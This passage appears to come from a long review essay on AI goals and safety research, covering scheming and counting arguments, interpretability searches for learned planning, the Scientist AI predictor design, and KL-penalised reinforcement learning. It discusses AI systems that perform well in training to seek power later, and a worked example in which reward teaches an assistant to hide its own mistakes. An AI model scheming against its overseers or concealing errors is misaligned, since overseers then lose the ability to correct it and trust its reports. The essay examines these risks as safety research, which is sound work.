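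In a follow-up, Ngo raised three objections to the argument, one of which was that heavily compressed knowledge is slow to use. All of chemistry follows from particle physics in principle, but it is very hard to derive in practice. A park ranger who learns evolutionary theory still remembers the facts about particular animals that it explains, so the ranger ends up storing more than before, with the theory organizing the facts. Ngo therefore weakened the premise to the claim that intelligence makes representations more systematic, with simple principles at the top and details underneath.

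Another objection was that minds might compress goals much less than beliefs, because beliefs have to match the world. Ngo doubts this, because wanting something is hard to separate from believing it would be good, and because a mind with many conflicting goals needs some way to settle unusual cases. Settling each case arbitrarily makes the mind's concepts more and more complicated, while looking for a principle that covers them all amounts to simplifying its goals.

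Ngo found the remaining objection the most convincing. Even if there is a general pressure towards simpler goals, an AI system has reason to keep its final goals unchanged, as Bostrom argued, and it might accept being somewhat less intelligent to do so. People would also try to prevent its goals from changing, but Ngo didn't want to rely on them succeeding.

### Shorter descriptions and changed goals

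A critic in the comments argued that Ngo had confused a shorter description of a goal with a different goal. Suppose a simple system has to choose a number from 1 to 10, and its goal is to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. A more intelligent version learns the concept of an even number and stores its goal as "choose an even number". This description is shorter, but the same numbers satisfy it. Another commenter pointed out that more intelligent minds also represent more things. Dogs seem to have more complicated goals than single-celled organisms, and people more complicated goals than dogs.

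Ngo replied that some goals stop making sense once someone understands the world better. Someone who thinks the earth is flat might want to reach its edge. Once they learn that it is round, they can keep this goal only by imagining a world in which the photographs from space are fakes and the known laws of physics are wrong. Adopting a related goal, such as reaching the poles or going into space, would be simpler. Ngo thinks something similar happens, to a lesser degree, with concepts that become messy. A person who cares about air may find out that it is mostly a mixture of nitrogen and oxygen, and then have to decide which other mixtures count as air.

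The disagreement depends on whether the compression loses anything. Replacing the list of even numbers with a rule loses nothing, so the goal stays the same. But suppose the original goal was to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 9. To keep it, the system has to store an exception to the rule about even numbers, which takes extra bits. If it drops the exception, it will accept 10 instead of 9, and its goal has changed. A predictor that drops a real exception needs more bits to encode the data whenever the exception turns up. A goal has no such data to match, so the only thing in the system that clearly favours keeping the 9 is the goal itself, which is why Ngo's last objection matters so much.

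Ngo's reply shows that learning can change a goal, but not what the new goal will be. An explorer who gives up on reaching the edge of the earth could choose the poles or space instead, and these would lead to very different expeditions. Even a commenter who defended the squiggle scenario put the chance that an uncontrolled superintelligence would spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles at only about one in four, and would not be shocked if such a system had goals far more complicated than ours.

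### Counting the goals that lead to scheming

Ngo's argument relies on deceptive alignment, so it matters how likely that is. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) examines whether advanced systems will perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a system somewhat above human level that pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation. This estimate assumes standard pretraining followed by RL from human feedback on long, realistic tasks.

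Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins during each training run. To score well without scheming, the system has to care about gold coins, something closely tied to them, or the reward itself. A schemer could care about paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because any of these goals might give it a reason to collect coins now and seek power later. According to the "strict counting argument", training will probably produce a schemer because more of the possible high-scoring systems are schemers.

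This argument treats training as a random draw in which every high-scoring network has the same chance. Carlsmith doubts that training works this way. If Bob strongly prefers Mexican food, knowing that his town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one is little help in predicting where he will eat. Even a huge imbalance might not matter much. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ schemers for every non-schemer, and each step of training can at least halve the set of remaining goals. Then 100 extra steps would overcome the imbalance, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps.

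Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would not produce a schemer. The argument assumes only that we don't know what kinds of network tend to result from training. Carlsmith admits it is informal and unprincipled.

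### How much a simpler goal saves

Another argument for expecting scheming rests on the assumption that, among the networks that score well, training produces the one with the shortest description. Since so many goals could motivate scheming, the simplest of them can emerge from training, while a non-schemer's goal has to fit the task. Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things being equal, but estimates that the difference in simplicity is tiny.

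Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complicated as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters. Even this exaggerates how much a schemer saves by not having honesty as a goal, because it also needs the concept of honesty in order to appear honest. It avoids only the extra machinery that turns a concept the network already has into a goal. If the network has $2^{50}$ concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any one of them, which takes 50 of the trillion parameters at one parameter per bit.

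Scheming also takes extra computation, as Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in 2019. Suppose a network can perform 10,000 steps in sequence, and a schemer needs 10 of them just to work out that performing well in training will serve its goal. That uses 0.1% of the available computation, a thousand times the one-millionth of parameters that a simpler goal saves in the more generous estimate. Carlsmith calls this a toy calculation, but expects the extra reasoning to matter more than the simpler goal.

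If training searched very hard for the simplest goal, it should produce strange results. A system trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximize hydrogen, if that happened to be the simplest goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction, and also notes that one common explanation for training's preference for simplicity doesn't readily extend to goals. The explanation is that simple hypotheses often predict well because patterns in the world are often simple. But unless some form of moral realism is true, there is no correct goal for a network to discover, so a simple goal has no similar advantage.

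It isn't clear that schemers have the simplest goals. Carlsmith reports that Hubinger and co-authors have suggested that minimizing next-token prediction error is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. This is part of why Hubinger is relatively optimistic about avoiding schemers in pretraining. Carlsmith doesn't see why minimizing prediction error should be much simpler than seeking reward.

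### The comparison with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that a similar argument would show that neural networks can't generalize from their training examples to new ones. In one experiment, researchers trained networks on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. A function that gets those 992 right could give any of 19,999 possible answers to each of the other problems, so nearly all such functions add badly. The networks nevertheless learned to solve new problems.

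Networks that do well on the training examples and badly on new ones do exist. In another experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, researchers deliberately trained networks to behave this way and found many of them close to the network that ordinary training produced, which got 98.5% of new examples right. Training clearly isn't a random draw from all the functions that fit its data.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with a puzzle about drawing a random line across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if we choose its endpoints at random, 1/4 if we choose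 its midpoint at random, and 1/2 by a third method. In the comments, the essay's author added that only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences for a creature as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Some commenters replied that a count is still evidence when we know little else, and the author agreed that it is worth something.

Belrose and Pope also object that "goal" may just be a convenient label for patterns in behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that gets many treatment plans from a language model and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Given enough plans, it might find one that exploits the classifier's mistakes, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating, but it wouldn't start plotting to prevent lawsuits. On this view, there may be no hidden fact about which of Armstrong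 and Mindermann's pairs is the true one.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The overfitting example is strong evidence against the strict counting argument, but justifying a figure that low also requires evidence that training avoids producing schemers.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay that they were counting the wrong things. Many programs can compute the same function, and a simple function has more of them because it leaves more of a program's bits free. In a 20,000-bit program, if a rule for addition takes 1,000 bits, the other 19,000 can be anything. Memorizing 992 sums takes at least 14,200 bits, which leaves at most 5,800 free. Programs that add correctly therefore outnumber programs that memorize by at least $2^{13{,}200}$ to one, so counting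 programs correctly predicts that networks will generalize.

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay observed that, with this way of counting, the counting argument and the simplicity argument are the same. A program that leaves its goal blank is shorter than one that specifies "helpfulness", and whatever random bits fill the blank will serve as its goal. The commenter's version assumes that training has already produced a capable system that can plan and deceive. It also predicts that the goal will be wrong, but not what the goal will be.

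One of the essay's authors replied that neural networks don't have to behave like programs on an idealized computer. Hubinger said he meant the idealized case only to expose a mistake in the essay's reasoning.

An experiment mentioned in the same discussion suggests that the training data can matter a great deal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right, whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin to random places in about 2% of training levels was enough to make the agent learn to collect it, even though an enormous number of strange goals would still have fitted the data.

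Carlsmith replied to the overfitting comparison that a hazy count can be reasonable even when it turns out to be wrong. Suppose Bob's town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, but last week he went golfing. Counting would have wrongly favored the cinema, but Bob's choice doesn't show that he avoids Chinese restaurants. Similarly, the fact that networks generalize is evidence against scheming only if it reveals a bias that works against schemers. It isn't obvious that it does, since a schemer pursues the same goal on new data as it did in training. If the bias is toward simplicity, we still have to ask whether schemers are simpler.

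Carlsmith agreed that direct evidence about which models training tends to produce would matter more than any counting argument. Belrose and Pope had sketched some evidence of this kind. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which makes long chains of reasoning difficult, and training favours functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly. A schemer needs to reason through several steps and then change its behaviour abruptly when it sees a safe opportunity. The point about depth is weaker for current models, which can write out long chains of reasoning before they act. Both points concern the computation that scheming requires, so they apply equally whether the schemer wants paperclips or staples.

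## 2022 to 2026: looking for optimizers inside trained networks, and designing predictors without them

We can't learn which networks training does produce by counting the ones it could produce, so researchers have also looked inside trained networks for anything that resembles search. They mainly use probes and activation patching. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information, such as a later move in a game, from a network's internal activity. In activation patching, researchers copy part of that activity from a run on one input into a run on another and see whether the output changes. A probe can show that information is present, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention such as patching.

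Even if we found a clear case of search in a network, we would learn little about the network's goals unless we also knew the search's objective and whether it would be the same on a different input.

### Learning a rule from examples in the prompt

Language models can learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. To find out how, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on a simple version of the problem. Each training problem used a new random linear function, usually with ten input variables. The network received ten inputs with their outputs and had to predict the output for an eleventh. Training reduced the squared error of that prediction and involved no reward.

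One way to solve such a problem is gradient descent on the examples. With a single input variable, we can start from the guess that the output is always zero and take one step to reduce the average error on $N$ examples. This gives the rule $y = wx$ with

$$w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the step size is 0.4. Then $w$ is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, and the prediction for an input of 3 is 6. If the examples are (1, −2) and (2, −4), $w$ is −2 and the prediction is −6.

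Von Oswald and colleagues showed that one simplified attention layer (the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens) can do exactly this calculation. They then found that training produces a layer that does it. The trained layer had the same error as a step of gradient descent, and so did layers with weights between the trained values and those they had worked out by hand. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent.

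The paper describes these networks as learned optimizers. If they are, their objective is to fit the examples in the current prompt. The two prompts above lead to opposite rules, and neither rule affects the next prompt. The optimization serves the prediction task and has no objective that persists across contexts. It is also a weak kind of search, because a single layer computes the result of a gradient step with one fixed sum, without comparing alternatives.

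It is unclear how far this extends to full language models. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposed that next-token training produces a similar process, which builds a temporary model of each sequence as the tokens arrive. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proved that training leads to one step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, but that in general it doesn't lead to plain gradient descent. A 2024 review, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, lists the internal objectives that transformers can optimize for as a key unknown.

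### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, normally combines a neural network with a separate search program that tries out sequences of moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search program. The network has 109 million parameters, takes in a position and gives a probability for each legal move. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate.

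If the network looks ahead, information about the rook's move should affect its choice of the knight's move. Jenner and colleagues patched in activity from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding those with an obvious connection to the first move or the alteration, the most influential lowered the log-odds by only 0.55. A probe also identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

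In another test, they set to zero one number that controls how much information flows from the third move's square back to the first move's square. The network computes about 1.5 million such numbers for each position. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this change was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

The network's developers trained it with cross-entropy to predict the recorded results of an earlier model's search, so the part that chooses moves learned a short code for what the search had preferred. Because the search was designed to find winning moves, the network's look-ahead serves a training task that contains a goal, and that goal stays the same from one chess position to the next. Training on the choices of a player who was trying to lose would use the same loss function and should favour look-ahead towards defeat. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the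 network compares several lines of play, which they would call search.

A network trained on a game need not learn to favour winning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they edited that activity to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the new board. It had a model of the game, but its task did not favour good moves over bad ones. Researchers have found planning mechanisms in networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) points out that those networks were trained for planning.

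Even when researchers have found a planning mechanism in a network and know what it is for, they can't assume that the network will act on its results. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which the middle layers of Leela's network find the winning move but its final output is a different move. The network's look-ahead works normally in these puzzles. In 97% of them, a second output, which estimates the chance of winning, is higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the chosen move. The correct move usually involves a sacrifice, and the later layers increasingly shift towards safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

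### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends with it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A pattern of activity inside the model representing "rabbit" appeared before the second line began, and changing that pattern changed both the final word and the words leading up to it.

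Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use this result to define planning. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to produce both that word (forward planning) and a context that suits it (backward planning). Their simplest test is the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model must have already selected "accountant" to predict that the next word is "an". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. When they suppressed the activity representing the planned word, the models did worse on these cases.

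The evidence of planning was weaker in rhyming couplets. The largest model found a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the representation of one rhyme with another at the end of the first line, the model switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the rest of the new line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original line had. The models mostly began the second line without a plan and retrieved the rhyme near the end. Occasionally they prepared a short phrase such as "in the night".

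*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that probes can be misleading evidence of planning. It covers three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. Ma and Rui then patched in activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Google's Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in any other model, because those models still relied on the last word of the first line. On ordinary text, a probe for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

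In all these cases, the objective comes from the first line of the poem or the start of the sentence and lasts for a few words. Planning a rhyme also helps with prediction, because the second line of a couplet usually rhymes with the first. The experiments don't establish which stage of training produced the planning, since Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Qwen models had gone through post-training as well as pretraining.

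Hanna and Ameisen suggest why learning to predict text might put little pressure on a network to plan. During pretraining, a model that gives "an" a low probability still receives the real word "an" as part of its next input, and "accountant" is then easy to predict. The mistake adds a few bits to its loss at one token. A model trained by reinforcement learning has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may face more pressure to plan. This fits the 2019 view that training on long tasks with rewards is more likely than pretraining to produce learned optimizers with lasting objectives.

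The open models in these studies are much weaker than the best current ones, and planning increased with size, so its near absence in small models is poor evidence about large ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) finds a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, and explaining planning or deception in the most advanced systems.

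### Measuring whether an agent pursues a goal

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B on a many-step task. This OpenAI model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and it was trained with rewards as well as prediction. The researchers showed it a grid with walls in a prompt and told it to reach a goal square, one step at a time.

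The model chose an optimal step 97% of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 79% of the time on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first.

The model also went towards keys when they were useless. When the grid had no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted steps were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This tendency is the closest thing in the study to an objective that didn't come from the prompt.

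Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid, to check whether the wrong steps came from a different goal or a bad map. The probe identified about 70% to 76% of the squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58% of the steps that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many of the errors came from a bad map. Another probe, used before the model had started to reason, predicted the next five steps exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

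But it isn't clear that the model uses the information these probes decode. Patching changed the model's choices only when Arghal and colleagues replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at certain tokens. They also used the goal in the prompt to work out which steps were correct on the reconstructed map, so the interpretation assumes that this goal is the model's own.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns against treating an objective in a prompt as one that the model developed itself. The paper begins with a machine that tosses two coins. One determines whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it announces that it will admit this. A quarter of the time it announces a plan to trade and hide the trade, but it never chooses a statement for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov argues that even when a model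 does choose misleading answers for their effect, the strategy may have come from the prompt or from training.

This is a useful warning about experiments that assign a model a role. But a goal that came from training could still be the model's own in any sense that matters for predicting its behaviour, just as people's goals can come from their upbringing. The more important question is whether the goal disappears when the prompt changes. The aim of reaching the goal square would disappear, but the attraction to keys might not.

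### Separating claims from facts

None of these studies found a general goal that a language model pursues regardless of the prompt, but none of their methods could rule one out. Another approach is to design the training so that such a goal is unlikely to arise. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out a plan for doing this, called Scientist AI. "Disinterested" here means that the predictor has no stake in what its predictions bring about.

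A language model learns what people write, including their mistakes and their expressions of desire. Bengio and colleagues plan to start by converting every source into true statements. If a website run by the Flat Earth Society claims that the earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the dataset would record that the website made this claim in 2025. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would enter the dataset as facts. Someone could then ask the predictor whether the society would claim that the earth is accelerating upwards and, separately, whether the earth really is, and get different answers.

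Most of the records would be claims, so the predictor has to learn about facts indirectly. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for a record. When the record is of someone's claim, the Explainer must include the possibility that the claim is true. Suppose 20 laboratories report that a compound is toxic, and accounting for each report separately takes 10 bits, or 200 bits in total. If stating that the compound is toxic takes 30 bits and accounts for all the reports, the factual explanation saves 170 bits.

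The target of training is a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from starting with a prior over models of the world and updating on the whole dataset. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours short descriptions, so the target is an ideal similar to Solomonoff's mixture.

Bengio and colleagues also make a compression argument. If a sentence means the same thing as a statement of fact and as something a person says, the predictor can use one representation for both. A hidden second meaning would need extra bits, and would have to explain the data better by enough to offset them. This is a reason to expect the predictor to interpret questions as people intend them, although they treat that as an assumption that needs testing. The argument doesn't explain why the predictor would have no goals of its own, and for that they rely on the training process.

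### Training without consequences

The proposed process trains a predictor without feedback from what happens after someone uses its predictions. The loss and weight updates come from a fixed dataset. Developers also may not choose between saved versions of the predictor by comparing how accurate they were in deployment, since that would favour versions that made their own forecasts come true. Results from deployment can enter a later dataset as ordinary observations, but developers may not use them to reward the predictor that caused them.

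The predictor still learns to answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own forecasts. In the earlier bank example, it could predict that forecasts of 50% and 99% would both prove correct. The scaffold chooses between them. It is ordinary software around the predictor that follows explicit rules people can inspect. One rule could be to publish the self-fulfilling forecast that leads to less harm, which here is 50%.

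The intensive care example is harder because no forecast is self-fulfilling. Bengio and colleagues say that the scaffold can then choose the forecast that comes closest. Here that is 70%, which again leaves the patient without extra care. Inspecting the rules helps only if someone notices that they have this effect.

A further safeguard, called the guardrail, might prevent this. It uses the predictor to estimate how much answering, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold. If the ward gives extra care whenever there is no forecast, publishing the 70% forecast raises the risk of death from 20% to 90%. This increases the log-odds by about 3.6, so any lower threshold would block the forecast. But if the ward gives no extra care without a forecast, the risk is 90% either way and the guardrail lets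 the forecast through. Bengio and colleagues state that their analysis assumes silence is the cautious option.

They also give a mathematical version of the training requirement, called consequence-invariance. Training must treat two predictors the same if they differ only by a swap of future events that changes neither the past nor the prior.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a marker on a number line that moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor publishes a chance of a step to the right between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true chance. A predictor could use this to push the marker towards +10 from either side, and its forecasts would always be correct. Swapping left and right turns it into a predictor that pushes towards −10. A predictor that itself satisfies the symmetry must stay the same after the swap, so it can't push towards +10 or −10. However, it could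 still push towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 in place. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the world has. Bengio and colleagues impose the requirement on training because they don't expect an imperfect predictor to satisfy the symmetry exactly. They acknowledge that this requirement is hard to verify from outside.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

If training reached its target exactly, the predictor would report the posterior probabilities and have no separate aim. Real training falls short of the target, so Bengio and colleagues try to limit the chance that it produces a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount.

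They sort all possible predictors into bands with similar loss. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are still random, and let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. Then at every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

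Suppose that at the start, at most one in a trillion predictors in each band is dangerous, and that training raises this fraction by at most a factor of a thousand. The chance of a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a billion, whichever band training ends up in. The proof simply averages this reasoning over the bands, so the result depends on the assumptions that dangerous predictors are rare at the start among predictors with similar loss and that training doesn't steer towards them.

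For the first assumption, Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the guardrail to approve 100 harmful messages to each, or 10,000 errors in the same direction. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of making all of them would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

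But a neural network's errors are unlikely to be independent. A network with one wrong rule, such as treating flattery as harmless, might make all 10,000 errors. If one random network in a million had that rule, the fraction would be $10^{-6}$. The paper's appendix acknowledges a similar possibility, that dangerous predictors may not be rare if many networks with similar loss make the same kind of harmful error.

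The argument depends heavily on the second assumption, because training is meant to find networks that are extremely rare at the start. Carlsmith's point about scheming applies here too, since enough training steps could overcome even an enormous imbalance. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training gives no signal about consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only if danger happened to be connected to something training does respond to. Comparing predictors with similar loss also excludes the ordinary effect of greater accuracy. This makes deliberate selection for harm implausible, but it doesn't establish how large an accidental effect could be.

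In practice, nobody can calculate either number directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar loss. This search could refute a claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim by finding none.

### Hidden optimizers and hostile hypotheses

Bengio and colleagues consider the possibility that training produces a learned optimizer anyway. They argue that the bound would still apply, because the optimizer could cause serious harm only by making a coordinated set of false predictions about safety, and such sets should be rare whatever produces them. The Explainer's statements might also reveal the optimizer, because people can read them and the predictor must assign them consistent probabilities. But they accept that a network could contain knowledge it can't express in those statements,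 so this is only a partial answer.

Another danger is that the ideal posterior might contain hostile agents, as in Christiano's argument about the universal prior. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can describe such agents without being one, and that asking questions about its explanations should expose them. If the evidence pointed to a hostile agent, the posterior would assign a high probability to the harm that agent might do, and the guardrail would become more cautious.

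This reply works for a hostile agent whose harmful effects the posterior predicts. But in Christiano's scenario, the agents control what their hypothesis predicts, so they could make it predict that everything is safe. The paper measures danger by the posterior's own probabilities, so the bound wouldn't count that error. Bengio and colleagues separately assume that the guardrail would be safe if it used the exact posterior. They leave open whether the data would be enough for the posterior to recognize the relevant dangers.

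Bengio and colleagues would have the scaffold run experiments and look for information under explicit rules, while the predictor only answers questions. This addresses a possible objection that a system without goals can't compete with agents, which do these things themselves. Rewarding the predictor for the scaffold's results would violate the argument's conditions.

### What remains to be built

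The paper presents a design and a mathematical argument, but no trained predictor. It specifies what converting text into claims and facts must achieve, but gives no algorithm. It proposes training the predictor from scratch because an existing language model would already have learned to imitate people. The arguments for accuracy assume unlimited data and computing power, and Bengio and colleagues haven't shown for any particular kind of harm that dangerous predictors are rare. They leave others to analyse interactions between several predictors, deliberate misuse, and the safety of agents built on the predictor.

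Such agents would be easy to make. According to the paper, a scaffold could use the predictor to screen proposals from an untrusted AI agent, and the whole system would then be an agent even though the predictor was not. Someone could also build the system described earlier, which sends the letter most likely to keep a voter at home. An honest predictor would make that system more effective, and the guardrail would block it only if its designers had listed keeping people from voting as a harm.

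## 2022 to 2026: how few bits post-training needs to change what a model does

Bengio and colleagues would train their predictor from scratch, but developers of current AI systems use post-training to change the behaviour of an existing language model. This can take very few bits, and the same number of bits can often produce the opposite behaviour.

### Reward with a KL penalty

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the developers subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the base model. Write $\pi_0(x)$ for the probability that the base model gives to a complete output $x$, $\pi(x)$ for its probability after training, and $r(x)$ for its reward. The developers look for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

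$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The KL divergence here is the extra code length needed to encode the new model's outputs with the base model's code, and $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes each unit of it. A high $\beta$ keeps the new model close to the base model.

In natural logarithms the divergence is the sum of $\pi(x)\ln\big(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x)\big)$, so we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

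$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Let $Z$ be its actual sum, and define

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Then $J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the optimal policy is $\pi^*$. It multiplies each output's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives this for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for an agent's whole trajectory.

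Suppose an assistant finds a mistake in its own work, and the base model has a 50% chance of reporting it and a 50% chance of hiding it. The grader gives a reward of 1 for reporting and 0 for hiding, and $\beta$ is 0.25. Reporting gets a weight of 0.5 × $e^4$ = 27.3 and hiding keeps its weight of 0.5, so the probability of reporting rises to 27.3/27.8, or 98%. The KL divergence from the base model is 0.87 bits. If the grader rewards hiding instead, the assistant hides the mistake 98% of the time, and the divergence is again 0.87 bits.

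The change would take more bits if the base model had given the rewarded answer a lower probability. If that probability were one in a million, the same reward and $\beta$ would raise it only to about 55 in a million. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 would raise it above 99%, which would take about 20 bits. In general, making a model always produce a particular output takes exactly as many bits as encoding that output with the base model.

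Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, in which the base model is the prior and the reward is evidence. A reward of 1 with $\beta$ = 0.25 has the same effect as evidence that favours one answer by 55 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for the phrase in the story about Ann and Ben. An agent that weighed reward against divergence would choose the resulting distribution, but a predictor would also arrive at it if someone told it that the text was of a kind the grader likes. We can't tell from the probabilities alone which of the two we have.

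Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward, losing variety and often fluency. They also cite a 2022 finding that average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The first few bits therefore raise reward the most, and quadrupling the divergence only about doubles the gain.

### A difference that the average hides

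Now suppose two models assign the same probabilities to all text except one token in a billion, where one model needs 10 bits more than the other. Ten bits is a factor of 1,024, enough to separate a probability of 50% from one of 0.05%. Averaged over all tokens, the difference is

$$\frac{10}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}=0.00000001\ \text{bits per token}.$$

A difference of 0.00000001 bits per token in average loss adds up to 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, over a trillion tokens. The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in late 2026 have two or three decimal places, too few to show it. Yet the difference could come from a rare token where an assistant with access to a bank account either sends the money or doesn't. Average loss weights each situation by how often it occurs in the text, regardless of the consequences.

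*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a related weakness of KL penalties with a simple proof. Suppose a trusted doctor never writes a particular lethal prescription, but a model trained to imitate the doctor gives it a probability of one in a million. The imitation is excellent, since using it to code the doctor's real prescriptions takes only about 0.0000014 extra bits each. A second model that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the doctor, because it gives a nonzero probability to a prescription the doctor never writes.

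### What a simple goal costs

Cohen and colleagues then ask how far an agent must diverge from its base model to pursue some goal almost perfectly. Their idealized base model is a Solomonoff-style mixture of programs, conditioned on observations of trusted people's actions. Every program in the mixture has a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then maximizes a utility function $U$. The variant is longer than the original program by the length of a description of $U$, the event and a target level of utility, plus a small constant.

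Suppose the extra length is 200 bits. Each variant then starts with at least $2^{-200}$ of the original program's weight. The two make the same predictions until the event occurs, so no amount of data before then changes that ratio. After the event, an agent can follow the variants for the rest of its life with a total of about 200 extra bits, or 0.0002 bits per action over a million actions.

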